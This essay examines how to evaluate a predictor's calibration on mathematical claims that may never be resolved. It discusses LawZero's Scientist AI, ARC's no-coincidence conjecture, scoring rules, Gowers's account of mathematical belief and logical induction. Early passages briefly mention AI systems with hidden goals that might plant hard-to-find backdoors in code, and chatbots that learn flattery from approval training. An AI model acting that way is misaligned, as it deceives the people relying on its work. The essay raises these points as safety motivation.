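# Testing a predictor's calibration on mathematical claims that may never be resolved

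## Scoring a predictor, and the problem of claims that stay open

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain, and anyone can check this against weather records. The check requires known outcomes, but an unproved mathematical claim may stay unresolved for decades or forever. Some proposals for safe AI would rely on a computer system's probabilities for such claims, including claims about whether a method for making AI safe works. Such a system has to be tested indirectly, and it is not obvious how much weight a good result deserves.

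### A system that returns probabilities

Scientist AI is a system designed by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its central component is a predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and returns a probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, for which the predictor returns 0.05. Developers train today's chatbots partly on users' approval, which rewards flattery. LawZero wants to train the predictor for calibration instead. The target would be the probabilities an ideal reasoner would infer from the same data, and the predictor would get no reward for what people do with its answers.

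*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor whose training data record measurements, program outputs and proved theorems as facts, and most other text as statements that a particular person made. An unproved conjecture therefore carries no "true" label, however many mathematicians believe it, and the predictor has to estimate the probability that it is true. The paper explicitly includes mathematical statements and suggests that a good proof sketch could justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network's immediate guess. It calls the predictor honest, meaning calibrated, fair and non-strategic, but an honest predictor can still be wrong for lack of data or computing power. The paper's safety argument concerns predictors with hidden goals and does not cover honest mistakes, so the quality of the predictor's probabilities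 needs separate evidence.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists AI safety among the fields of research that the system should speed up. An earlier research plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposes that researchers use Scientist AI to help find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible and, if so, how to build one. An AI with goals of its own might offer a design that serves those goals, such as code with a back door too subtle for people to find. A predictor without goals would have no motive to do so. But some of its output would be credences (the probabilities it assigns to particular claims) in alignment conjectures, which are unproved claims about whether an AI design or training scheme has some safety property. Researchers would then have to decide how much to rely on a credence of 0.7 from this predictor.

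The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on the theory of alignment. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC's version is a conjecture about circuits, which are computations wired together from simple gates, and one property so unlikely that a circuit behaving randomly would practically never have it. According to the conjecture, every circuit with the property can be paired with a short hint that satisfies a fast checking program, while for 99% of random circuits no hint would satisfy it. ARC hopes that the hint points to the structure that explains the coincidence.

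A trained neural network is an unlikely object too, since it does far better on its training data than a random network would. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain that performance from the network's internals. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the eventual aim as estimating how often a model would do something catastrophic without having to observe a catastrophe in tests. If the no-coincidence conjecture is false, ARC may lose confidence that such explanations exist and change direction, so a trustworthy credence in the conjecture would be useful. The conjecture is about circuits rather than AI systems, so it bears on alignment only indirectly. Opinion on it is split, and in the discussion beneath *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one of the conjecture's proposers remarks that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false.

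### Ten claims, scored by hand

Suppose a predictor has judged at a glance, without trying any divisions, whether each of ten numbers is prime. Arithmetic fixes the truth of each claim, so all of the predictor's uncertainty is logical uncertainty, meaning that it has not worked out an answer that follows from what it already knows. The credences below are invented, but the outcomes are real.

| Claim | Credence | Outcome (1 = true) | Squared difference |
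|---|---|---|---|
| 101 is prime | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,009 is prime | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 7,919 is prime | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,007 is prime | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3,599 is prime | 0.9 | 0 (59 × 61) | 0.81 |
| 11,311 is prime | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 1,001 is prime | 0.2 | 0 (7 × 11 × 13) | 0.04 |
| 1,111 is prime | 0.2 | 0 (11 × 101) | 0.04 |
| 2,001 is prime | 0.2 | 0 (3 × 23 × 29) | 0.04 |
| 12,321 is prime | 0.2 | 0 (111 × 111) | 0.04 |

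The Brier score is the mean of the last column, the squared differences between credences and outcomes. They add up to 1.65, so the score is 0.165. Lower is better, and a score of 0 requires complete certainty and no mistakes. Because the differences are squared, a forecaster does best by stating what she believes. If she believes that a claim has probability p and states c, her expected penalty is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c², which equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p). She controls only the first term, which is zero when c = p. The second term remains whatever she states, so a perfectly calibrated predictor can still have a Brier score well above zero, as Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*.

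Expected calibration error measures only how closely credences match frequencies. The usual method sorts the claims into bins by credence, finds the gap between the average credence and the fraction true in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the claims. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) gives this method for yes/no outcomes. The table has two bins of five claims each. At 0.9, four of the five claims are true, a gap of 0.1. At 0.2, one of the five is true, so there is no gap. The bins have equal weight, so the expected calibration error is 0.05. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also defines a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.1. With so few claims, a single different outcome would change a bin's frequency by 0.2, so these figures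 are weak evidence of how well calibrated the predictor is.

Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher credences than false ones, regardless of calibration. One common measure pairs every true claim with every false one, which makes 25 pairs here. The true claim has the higher credence in 16 pairs, the two tie in 8, and the order is wrong in one (11,311 against 3,599). Counting each tie as half gives 20 out of 25, or 0.8, while blind guessing would average 0.5. Because only the order matters, halving all ten credences would ruin the calibration but leave the score at 0.8.

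A forecaster who knows only that half of these numbers are prime, and so answers 0.5 every time, puts all her claims in one bin. Half of them are true, so her expected calibration error is exactly 0, which is better than the predictor's. But she cannot tell a prime such as 101 from a composite such as 1,001. Her discrimination is 0.5, and her Brier score of 0.25 is worse than the predictor's. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) warns of a similar trick, in which random guesses on a balanced test set bring the calibration error to about zero. A predictor that returned 0.3 for every alignment scheme would be perfectly calibrated if 30% of the schemes worked, but it would not help anyone choose between them.

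A constant forecast can be better calibrated than a trained model. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to state its confidence in its own answers to addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on other kinds of questions. They compared it with a constant forecast, which gave every answer the single confidence that scored best on the training questions. On multiplication and division, the constant had a calibration error of 0.085 and the fine-tuned model 0.190, though their Brier scores were nearly equal at 0.153 and 0.155. On questions with several correct answers, which GPT-3 got right far more often than the training questions, the constant's calibration error rose to 0.311, compared with the model's 0.164. So the constant does well only as long as the base rate doesn't change, and nobody knows the base rate for alignment conjectures.

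### When the outcome is missing

All of these measures need outcomes, and an open claim has no known outcome. Even a proof would supply only one. If a predictor gives a claim 0.7 and the claim turns out true, the squared difference is 0.09. A predictor that returned 0.99 for every claim, true or false, would have scored better on this one. Calibration is a property of a collection of credences, so a single outcome cannot show whether 0.7 was well judged or far too low.

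Waiting for a claim to be resolved also fails when the claim has to guide a decision before then. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a small case from ARC's own work. The team had conjectured that, for any computation with random inputs, analysing the computation's structure can give a strictly better estimate of its average output than running it on random samples. The conjecture held up in several special cases. After about six months and about a person-year of work, just as the team was about to publish, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the team verified in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A credence in the conjecture would have been useful before that work, when the outcome was still unknown.

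The counterexample disproves only a reformulated version of the conjecture. The team calls the paper's main conjecture "very likely false", which is again a credence. Losing a person-year of work by finding out late is tolerable, but someone who deploys a powerful AI system because they trust an alignment conjecture may face worse consequences if it turns out to be false.

### True, provable, resolved, resolved by whom

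A credence also has to be about the right event, and with open mathematical claims four events are easy to confuse: that the claim is true, that it is provable, that somebody resolves it (proves or disproves it) by a given date, and that this system resolves it.

ARC thinks that its own example, the no-coincidence conjecture, is probably independent of ZFC if true, meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics allow neither a proof nor a disproof. This is because some circuit might have the unlikely property by chance, and ARC expects that no proof could rule this out, however implausible it is. Someone could therefore reasonably hold a high credence that the conjecture is true and a low one that it is provable. A scoring scheme that requires a proof or disproof from those axioms might never be able to score a prediction about the conjecture.

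The probability that a claim is true is also easily confused with the probability that it will be proved by a certain date. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven open problems that carry a prize, within the year. One of these is the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The day after that post, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove a generalized form of the hypothesis in Lean. Bernhard Riemann had called the hypothesis "very probable" in 1859, and a forecaster could consistently have given 0.95 to its truth and 0.05 to an AI proof in 2026, in which case the proof would count in favor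 of the first forecast and against the second.

Whether a particular system will resolve a claim depends on its skill and on how much computing time it gets. Hilton and colleagues call the person-year they spent on the conjecture a strategic mistake, even given what they knew at the time, mainly because AI systems would predictably have had a good chance of solving so formal a problem in the near future. This reason concerns who would settle the conjecture and when, so it would hold even if the conjecture had turned out true.

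For proofs, the probabilities at least have a fixed order. Provided that the axioms prove only true statements,

P(this system proves it by date d) ≤ P(someone proves it by d) ≤ P(it is provable) ≤ P(it is true).

The probability that a claim will be resolved can be higher or lower than the probability that it is true, because a disproof also counts as resolution. A claim with a 0.02 probability of being true may have a 0.95 probability of being resolved within a month if a counterexample is easy to find. A predictor that returns a low probability because it cannot find a proof has estimated the chance of a proof instead of the event it was asked about.

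Forecasting researchers have met a similar obstacle. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, which resolve, and that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to other kinds. For questions about cause and effect, where nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, the Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which its researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. In mathematics, researchers can instead test a predictor on conjectures that mathematicians have since resolved, provided that it has not already learned the answers. They can also generate statements by a procedure that makes the truth known or later computable, as Lin and colleagues did with arithmetic. On claims that remain open, they can check whether the predictor's credences are consistent, for instance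 whether those for a claim and its negation add up to 1.

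## What a probability for an unproved mathematical claim means

A coin can land either way, but a conjecture is not true on some days and false on others. It is therefore unclear what a credence of 0.7 in a conjecture amounts to, and by the ordinary laws of probability an ideal reasoner would never have one. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, illustrate the problem with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The puzzle needs only these premises:

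1. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of everything that follows from them.
2. A finite calculation settles the digit, so either the claim or its negation follows from the axioms.
3. The probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 1.

An ideal reasoner's credence in the claim is therefore 1 or 0. If the digit is a 7, she must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this ability to see every consequence of one's beliefs logical omniscience. The same is true of any conjecture the axioms decide, even if the shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down.

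People often defend the laws of probability by arguing that someone whose credences break them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, a bookie can exploit a reasoner merely by knowing a logical fact that she doesn't. Suppose her credence that the digit is a 7 is 0.1, so she will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it is. A bookie who has calculated the digit buys the ticket from her if it is a 7 and sells her one if it isn't. He cannot lose, though her only failing is that she hasn't done the calculation.

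### Reasoners with limited time

The natural reply is to require less of the reasoner. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a person's credences need to respect an implication only once she knows about it. In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman developed a related idea, in which a reasoner's probabilities have to agree only with what she can deduce from a limited stock of sentences. Someone who has not calculated the digit may then have a credence between 0 and 1 that it is a 7.

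These proposals permit an intermediate credence but don't determine which one. She knows that the digit is exactly one of 0 to 9, so her ten credences must add up to 1, but she could still give 0.9 to the 7. Garrabrant and colleagues make this criticism of such relaxations in general.

A credence in an unproved statement can be treated as a fair price for a bet on it. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models such bets using probability and the theory of algorithms, and comments that some subjectivity would remain. Logical induction also starts from bets, treating credences as prices that no efficient trading strategy can exploit forever. However, knowing what someone would pay for a bet does not explain what makes that price reasonable, and a bet on an open conjecture may never pay out.

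Frequencies are more informative where they are available. About a tenth of the calculated digits of π are 7s, so 0.1 is a sensible credence for a digit that nobody has a better way to predict. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, gives an example with no randomness. He took five digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, starting at the 201st, and added the number they form to 1,000,000. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so before checking he gave his number a 7% chance of being prime. The number, 1,006,441, turned out to be prime. The 7% was still reasonable, because his recipe was one of many he could have used, and he had no reason to think it favored primes.

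A reasoner with limited time can also improve on the base rate without reaching certainty. Barak, in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique, or do algorithms believe in unicorns?*, imagines a network of n points with one largest group of k points that are all linked to each other, where k is n^0.49. The network completely determines whether point 17 belongs to the group, so an observer with unlimited time would answer 0 or 1, but finding the group may take far too long. With 10,000 points the group has about 91 members, so a sensible starting credence is 0.009. If every other pair of points is linked with probability 1/2, members tend to have slightly more links than non-members. If point 17 has 5,100 links, which is about four times as likely for a member as for a non-member, the credence rises to about 0.036.

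Barak requires such estimates to be calibrated, meaning that the average estimate equals the average true value when the hidden group is drawn from the assumed distribution. This is calibration over a population of networks. A famous conjecture does not come with a population, so anyone who wants to interpret a credence in it as a frequency has to find a population for it.

### Credences about reasons

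Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 4 is the sum of two odd primes. It was open when Gowers wrote, but he describes mathematicians as extremely confident that it is true. He proposes that this confidence is really about the existence of certain arguments, which need not be rigorous proofs. If the conjecture were false, a kind of miracle would have to occur, and the miracle would have an explanation, but there is probably no such explanation. This "probably" does describe a frequency, because only a few of the miracles in the same class have explanations, and so only a few occur.

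ARC's conjecture starts from a principle that connects reasons with truth, namely that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. Gowers extends this no-coincidence principle to a no-miracle principle, because some surprises have no natural probability. For instance, if P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find an answer whenever it could quickly check one. It is easy to check a proposed factorization by multiplying the two primes. It would be astonishing if this alone made factorizing easy, though nobody can say how improbable it would be.

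Gowers's clearest case is the normality of π. A number is normal if every string of digits appears in it as often as it would in random digits, so that 137, for example, makes up one in 1,000 of the three-digit strings. When Gowers wrote, mathematicians could not even rule out that the digits of π are all 0s and 1s from some point on. He was still confident that π is normal, because any bias would need a reason, and almost every reason he could imagine would produce a bias that showed up within the first million digits. People had calculated 62.8 trillion digits without finding one. Decimal digits also depend on the number 10, which seems to have nothing to do with π, so it is hard to picture a proof of bias.

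This kind of reasoning can fail. The number e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925 to fourteen decimal places. Someone who calculated only twelve would see nothing but 9s after the point and might conclude that it was a whole number. Someone who had calculated nothing would have thought it extremely unlikely that such an arbitrary-looking number was within a trillionth of a whole number. Gowers calls this second judgment perfectly reasonable, although it is wrong. Advanced number theory explains why, by giving a series whose first two terms are whole numbers and whose remaining terms are tiny. He argues that π is a safer case because a bias in its digits would have to start after trillions of them, whereas the pattern in e^(π√163) stops after twelve decimal places.

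The relevant class also changes with what a person knows. Most people, if asked whether (1 + √2)³⁰ is close to a whole number, would class it with other arbitrary-looking expressions and say no. Someone who knows that (1 + √2)³⁰ + (1 − √2)³⁰ is exactly a whole number, and that the second term is only about 3 × 10⁻¹², would say yes. Two people can therefore have very different credences in the same claim without either reasoning badly.

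### What small cases show

Computers have verified Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The philosopher Alan Baker argued in 2007 that such checks should add little to anyone's confidence in the conjecture, and that they do in fact add little to mathematicians' confidence. Almost all whole numbers are larger than any limit a computer can reach, so the numbers checked are "minuscule" and may not be typical.

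Gowers replies that the size of the numbers checked matters only if there is reason to expect small numbers to behave differently, which varies from problem to problem. He accepts that verification alone would leave some doubt about Goldbach, since number theory contains statements whose first counterexample is enormous. But mathematicians have also counted the ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes. There are 6 ways for 100, 28 for 1,000 and 127 for 10,000. The count fluctuates but grows on average, so, as Baker had already pointed out, the conjecture was most likely to fail for small numbers.

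Gowers finds the close match between the counts and a prediction most persuasive. In many ways, primes behave as if each large number n had been picked at random with probability about 1/log n, after an adjustment for small divisors. The adjusted model predicts, for example, that if an even number is divisible by 3, its count of prime pairs will be roughly double that of even numbers of similar size that are not. (If n is a multiple of 3 and p is not, then n − p isn't either, so it is more likely to be prime.) The real counts fit the model's predictions remarkably well, as do counts of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2).

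Bayes's formula shows why these two kinds of evidence differ so much. If hypothesis A implies observation B, then after seeing B the credence in A should be

P(A | B) = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)].

Learning that 10,000,000 is a sum of two primes barely raises a credence of 0.5 in Goldbach's conjecture, because this would almost certainly be true even if the conjecture failed somewhere else. If it has a 0.99 chance of being true when the conjecture is false, the credence rises only to 0.503. The close match in the tables can raise credence in the random model of the primes much more. If so close a match had only a 0.01 chance when primes don't follow the model, credence in the model rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and under the model Goldbach's conjecture is almost certain. These numbers are only illustrative, and Gowers calls such reasoning "pseudo-Bayesian" because mathematicians rarely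 put figures on their beliefs.

A calculation can be evidence for a conjecture even though its result was already implicit in the axioms. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, by Asvin G., argues that the information gained is about the conjecture rather than the data. Although the outcome of checking a special case is not a matter of chance, it can raise a mathematician's confidence in the conjecture from 50% to 95%.

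### Why the statement has to be natural

All this evidence fits another conjecture equally well, namely that no power of 2^1,000,000,000 is a sum of two primes, but every other even number greater than 2 is. Nobody believes this, and Gowers can explain why. Goldbach's conjecture is false only if the primes are arranged in some unlikely way, so that no two of them sum to some huge even number. But the altered conjecture would be false if the primes were distributed as usual, so the failure to find any unlikely arrangement does not support it.

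The altered conjecture is also unnatural, because it depends on an arbitrary constant. Gowers suggests that a statement is more natural the less it relies on such constants, but he adds that new knowledge can change what looks natural. For example, straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide the inside into regions. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling again would give 32, but a little geometry shows that the count never exceeds the fourth power of the number of points, so it cannot keep doubling. The simplest polynomial that fits the first five counts gives 31. Gowers puts the chance that an exact formula of this kind exists at 3/4, and the chance of getting 31 if there is no such formula at 1/6. Learning that the sixth count is 31 raises his credence in the formula to 18/19, or about 0.95.

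I find this account of mathematicians' confidence convincing for problems like Goldbach's, but it has a gap that matters for a predictor.

Nobody has listed the miracles in a class and counted how many have explanations, so "few" is a judgment from experience. Gowers also doesn't justify the no-miracle principle, and says he finds it rather mysterious. The principle may give little support to an alignment conjecture, such as a claim that some training scheme keeps a model's rate of dangerous behavior below a threshold. Such a claim involves an arbitrary threshold and many details of the design, so the scheme could fail without a miracle.

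### What the Scientist AI predictor approximates

LawZero's predictor has a more exact target than a mathematician's judgment. Bengio and colleagues start from a prior, a probability distribution over the ways an enormous set of statements could be true or false. Conditioning the prior on the training data gives the posterior, and training pushes the predictor towards it. They write that the posterior can be 0 or 1 for proved theorems, contradictions and other deductive consequences of the data. If the data include the axioms, any conjecture that can be proved or disproved from them is such a consequence, even if no one has yet done so. On this reading, the target for such a conjecture is 0 or 1, and a predictor that answers 0.7 is off by either 0.3 or 0.7.

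Under the formal definitions, a statement is deducible if the prior, given the evidence, assigns it a probability of 0 or 1, so deducibility depends on the prior as well as on logic. Bengio and colleagues also mention that their causal models do not handle logical constraints natively. The definitions alone therefore do not seem to rule out a prior that assigns 0.5 to an unproved theorem. But elsewhere they explicitly idealize over all possible deductions, and then the puzzle about ideal reasoners applies in full.

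They do not expect a real predictor to reach this ideal. Deductions can take a lot of computation, and they attribute intermediate answers to deducible questions to limited computing power. They leave quantifying that uncertainty to future work, but it is the only uncertainty about an open conjecture. The posterior can't be used to show that 0.7 is the right answer for a predictor with a given amount of computing time, because 0.9 is closer to the target if the conjecture is true and further away if it is false. Giving the 0.7 a meaning requires considering reasoners with limited computing power, for instance by asking how often claims are true when the predictor gives them 0.7 after a similar amount of computing time.

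The paper's requirement of epistemic caution does not settle this either, because a predictor could meet it by answering 0.5 to every open conjecture. With a tolerance of 0.1, the predictor violates the requirement only if it answers above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. For a decidable conjecture, only confident wrong answers violate it.

The paper's main suggestion for improving on an immediate guess is to use proof sketches. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements relevant to the conjecture, such as the lemmas of a possible proof. These statements are latent variables, meaning their truth values are not in the data and the predictor has to estimate them. The predictor samples truth values for the statements, estimates the conjecture's probability in each case and averages the results.

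In an invented example, a predictor's immediate guess for a conjecture is 0.6. The Explainer then proposes two lemmas that together imply the conjecture. The predictor gives the first lemma 0.9, and the second 0.8 if the first is true, so both hold with probability 0.72. It gives the conjecture 0.4 if at least one lemma is false. The conjecture's revised probability is therefore 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.4, or about 0.83. An omniscient reasoner would gain nothing from the sketch, since she would already know whether the lemmas were true. The sketch can help a limited predictor, but the 0.83 is only as reliable as the credences in the lemmas. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a device for efficient computation and not as an independent source of truth.

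They also remark that "the posterior is below b" is a mathematical claim that is either true or false, because the prior, the data and Bayes's rule fix the posterior. This holds even when the original question is about something unobservable, such as a person's intentions. If the posterior probability that someone intended to deceive is 0.3, then "the posterior is below 0.5" is true. The predictor can support such threshold judgments if its error is small enough. With an error of at most 0.05, for example, an answer between 0.25 and 0.55 guarantees that the posterior lies between 0.2 and 0.6.

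Asking about the posterior instead of the conjecture itself doesn't help when the conjecture is decidable. If the posterior is 0 or 1, "the posterior is below 0.5" is true exactly when the conjecture is false, so it is just as hard to establish. A predictor that gives the conjecture a probability of 0.7 should give the statement about the posterior 0.3, and neither answer shows how far off the predictor is.

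### When the axioms settle nothing

The puzzle about ideal reasoners assumes that the axioms prove either the claim or its negation. They prove neither for an independent statement, which may still be true. For example, if Goldbach's conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and a finite calculation would confirm this and disprove the conjecture. So if the usual axioms cannot disprove it, there is no counterexample, and a proof that the conjecture is independent would also show that it is true. Gowers thinks the normality of π may be unprovable, but a proof of its independence would not show whether it was true, because normality concerns what happens in the limit and no finite number of digits could refute it.

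Logicians disagree about what an ideal reasoner should believe about a statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute. One option is to spread probability over all the consistent ways of extending the axioms, some of which make the statement true and others false. Logical induction does this, and its probability for such a statement settles strictly between 0 and 1. Another option is to impose a condition that Gaifman introduced in 1964. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) describes it as connecting the probability of a statement about all cases with the limit of the probabilities for finitely many cases. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, an ideal reasoner is certain that it holds for the first thousand even numbers, the first million and so on. Under Gaifman's condition, the reasoner must then be certain of the whole conjecture, even if no proof exists.

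*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probabilities that meet this condition, with the interpretation of arithmetic held fixed, and shows that none of them is definable in arithmetic. Every computable function is definable in arithmetic, and so is the limit of any computable sequence of approximations. If the Scientist AI posterior met the condition, no program could compute it or even converge on it.

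Calibration still makes sense for statements that are independent of the usual axioms but have a truth value. A predictor's credences in them can match how often they are true, although proofs from those axioms could never confirm the match. Most mathematicians regard statements about whole numbers as true or false even when they are independent. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is about finite circuits and programs, which whole numbers can encode, so on this view it has a truth value even if, as ARC expects, it has no proof in ZFC.

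The continuum hypothesis says that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. It is a harder case because ZFC neither proves nor refutes it, and mathematicians disagree about whether it is even true or false. If it is neither, calibration does not apply to a credence of 0.8 in it. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy guarantees to determinate claims, though they have contested moral and empirical claims in mind. A predictor could still give a probability that ZFC proves the continuum hypothesis. That claim is determinate, and its correct probability is 0 if ZFC is consistent.

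## Logical induction and its calibration theorems

A reasoner with limited time cannot satisfy the ordinary laws of probability, and the relaxed versions are too weak. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard between the two. It treats credences as prices and requires that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited money by trading at those prices. The paper proves that a computer program can meet this standard, and that any program that does is calibrated in the long run, though only in a qualified sense.

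### A market in mathematical claims

Time in this theory runs in days numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A deductive process produces a growing list of theorems, much as a community of mathematicians might by submitting computer-checked proofs to a public database. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ …, where Dₙ is the list on day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

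The reasoner tries to anticipate the results of this process. Each day she sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. The price on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is her credence in φ. It is also the price in dollars at which she must buy or sell any number of shares that are each worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A market is a computable sequence of such price lists.

A trader is a program that trades with the predictor. On day n it produces a strategy, which turns the prices up to and including that day into orders to buy and sell. It must produce the strategy in time polynomial in n, for example in at most n² or 5n³ steps, so in the long run it cannot base its day-n orders on digits of π that take 2ⁿ steps to calculate. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a trader may not switch abruptly from buying to selling as a price passes 50 cents.

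Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a day's orders from a trader that knows a little arithmetic and is skeptical about Goldbach's conjecture:

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | $0.90 | buy 4 | $3.60 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | $0.05 | sell 3 | −$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | $0.98 | sell 1 | −$0.98 |

The trader pays $2.47 in total. Selling a share that it does not own means owing $1 if the sentence is true.

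The trader's gain or loss depends on which sentences are true. If 1 + 1 = 2, its four shares are worth $4 and it owes nothing on the second sentence. After subtracting the $2.47, it is $1.53 ahead if Goldbach's conjecture is false and $0.53 ahead if it is true. Until the deductive process proves that 1 + 1 = 2, the accounts must also allow for the possibility that 1 + 1 ≠ 2, in which case the trader has lost $5.47 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and $6.47 if it is true. The proof rules out both losses, so the trader is then at least $0.53 ahead.

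### What counts as exploiting the market

These four amounts are the trader's plausible net worths. More generally, a plausible net worth on day n is the value of everything the trader holds, including cash, under some assignment of truth values that makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". The assignment may still contain contradictions that the deductive process has not yet ruled out.

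A trader exploits the market if its plausible net worths, over all days and all such assignments, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Such a trader can gain without limit while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's lowest plausible net worth is -$4.50, on day 9. From day 10 on, its net worth grows by 50 cents a day without limit, so it exploits the market.

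A trader can also exploit credences in sentences that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. The simplest case is an independent sentence and its negation. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true under every remaining assignment, so the shares are worth at least $10 and the trader is at least $5 ahead. If the prices don't change, it can repeat the purchase every day and exploit the market, even though the process never establishes which shares pay out. Credences can therefore be demonstrably bad even when the claims stay open, and consistency tests for real models rely on the same idea.

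A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. Unlike the classical betting argument, the criterion allows a bookie to win one bet by calculating a digit of π, because a single win brings only a limited gain, which does not count as exploitation.

Their main theorem is that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion.

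### How the algorithm sets its prices

The proof of the theorem describes an explicit program. The main difficulty is that traders respond to the day's prices, so the program has to account for the orders its prices will cause. One example is a sentence stating that its own price today is below 50 cents, which is true and worth buying if the price is below 50 cents, and false and worth selling otherwise. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Requiring orders to vary continuously with price removes the problem, because between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells there must be a price at which it does neither.

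The program combines three procedures:

1. The first puts each trader on a budget of b dollars. It scales down any order that could take the trader's losses beyond b under some assignment still consistent with the deductive process.
2. The second merges all the traders into one large firm. It lists every polynomial-time trader, admits the first n of them by day n, and gives trader number k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). The weights shrink so fast that the firm can never lose more than $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.
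3. The third sets prices so that the firm gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, whatever is true. These amounts add up to less than $1 over all days. The firm therefore cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader in it.

Suitable prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed point theorem. If we raise the price of everything the firm wants to buy and lower the price of everything it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between 0 and 1, the theorem implies that some list of prices stays the same. At those prices the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit. The program tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one close enough to such a list.

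### Believing theorems before anyone proves them

The first consequence of the criterion is called provability induction. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … be a sequence of theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

If the sentences are all disprovable instead, Pₙ(φₙ) → 0.

The program that writes the sentences must be fast, but proving them may take far longer. Suppose another, slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2. The axioms do not prove this for all inputs at once, but they do prove it for each particular input n, because one can run the program on n and look at the result. That run might take 2^(2ⁿ) steps. By provability induction, the price of "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is still close to 1 on day n, once n is large enough.

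This is because a trader could otherwise profit from the pattern. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, the trader could buy one share, wait for the deductive process to prove the sentence, collect at least a cent of profit and start again. Its gains would grow without limit while it never risked more than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough earlier ones.

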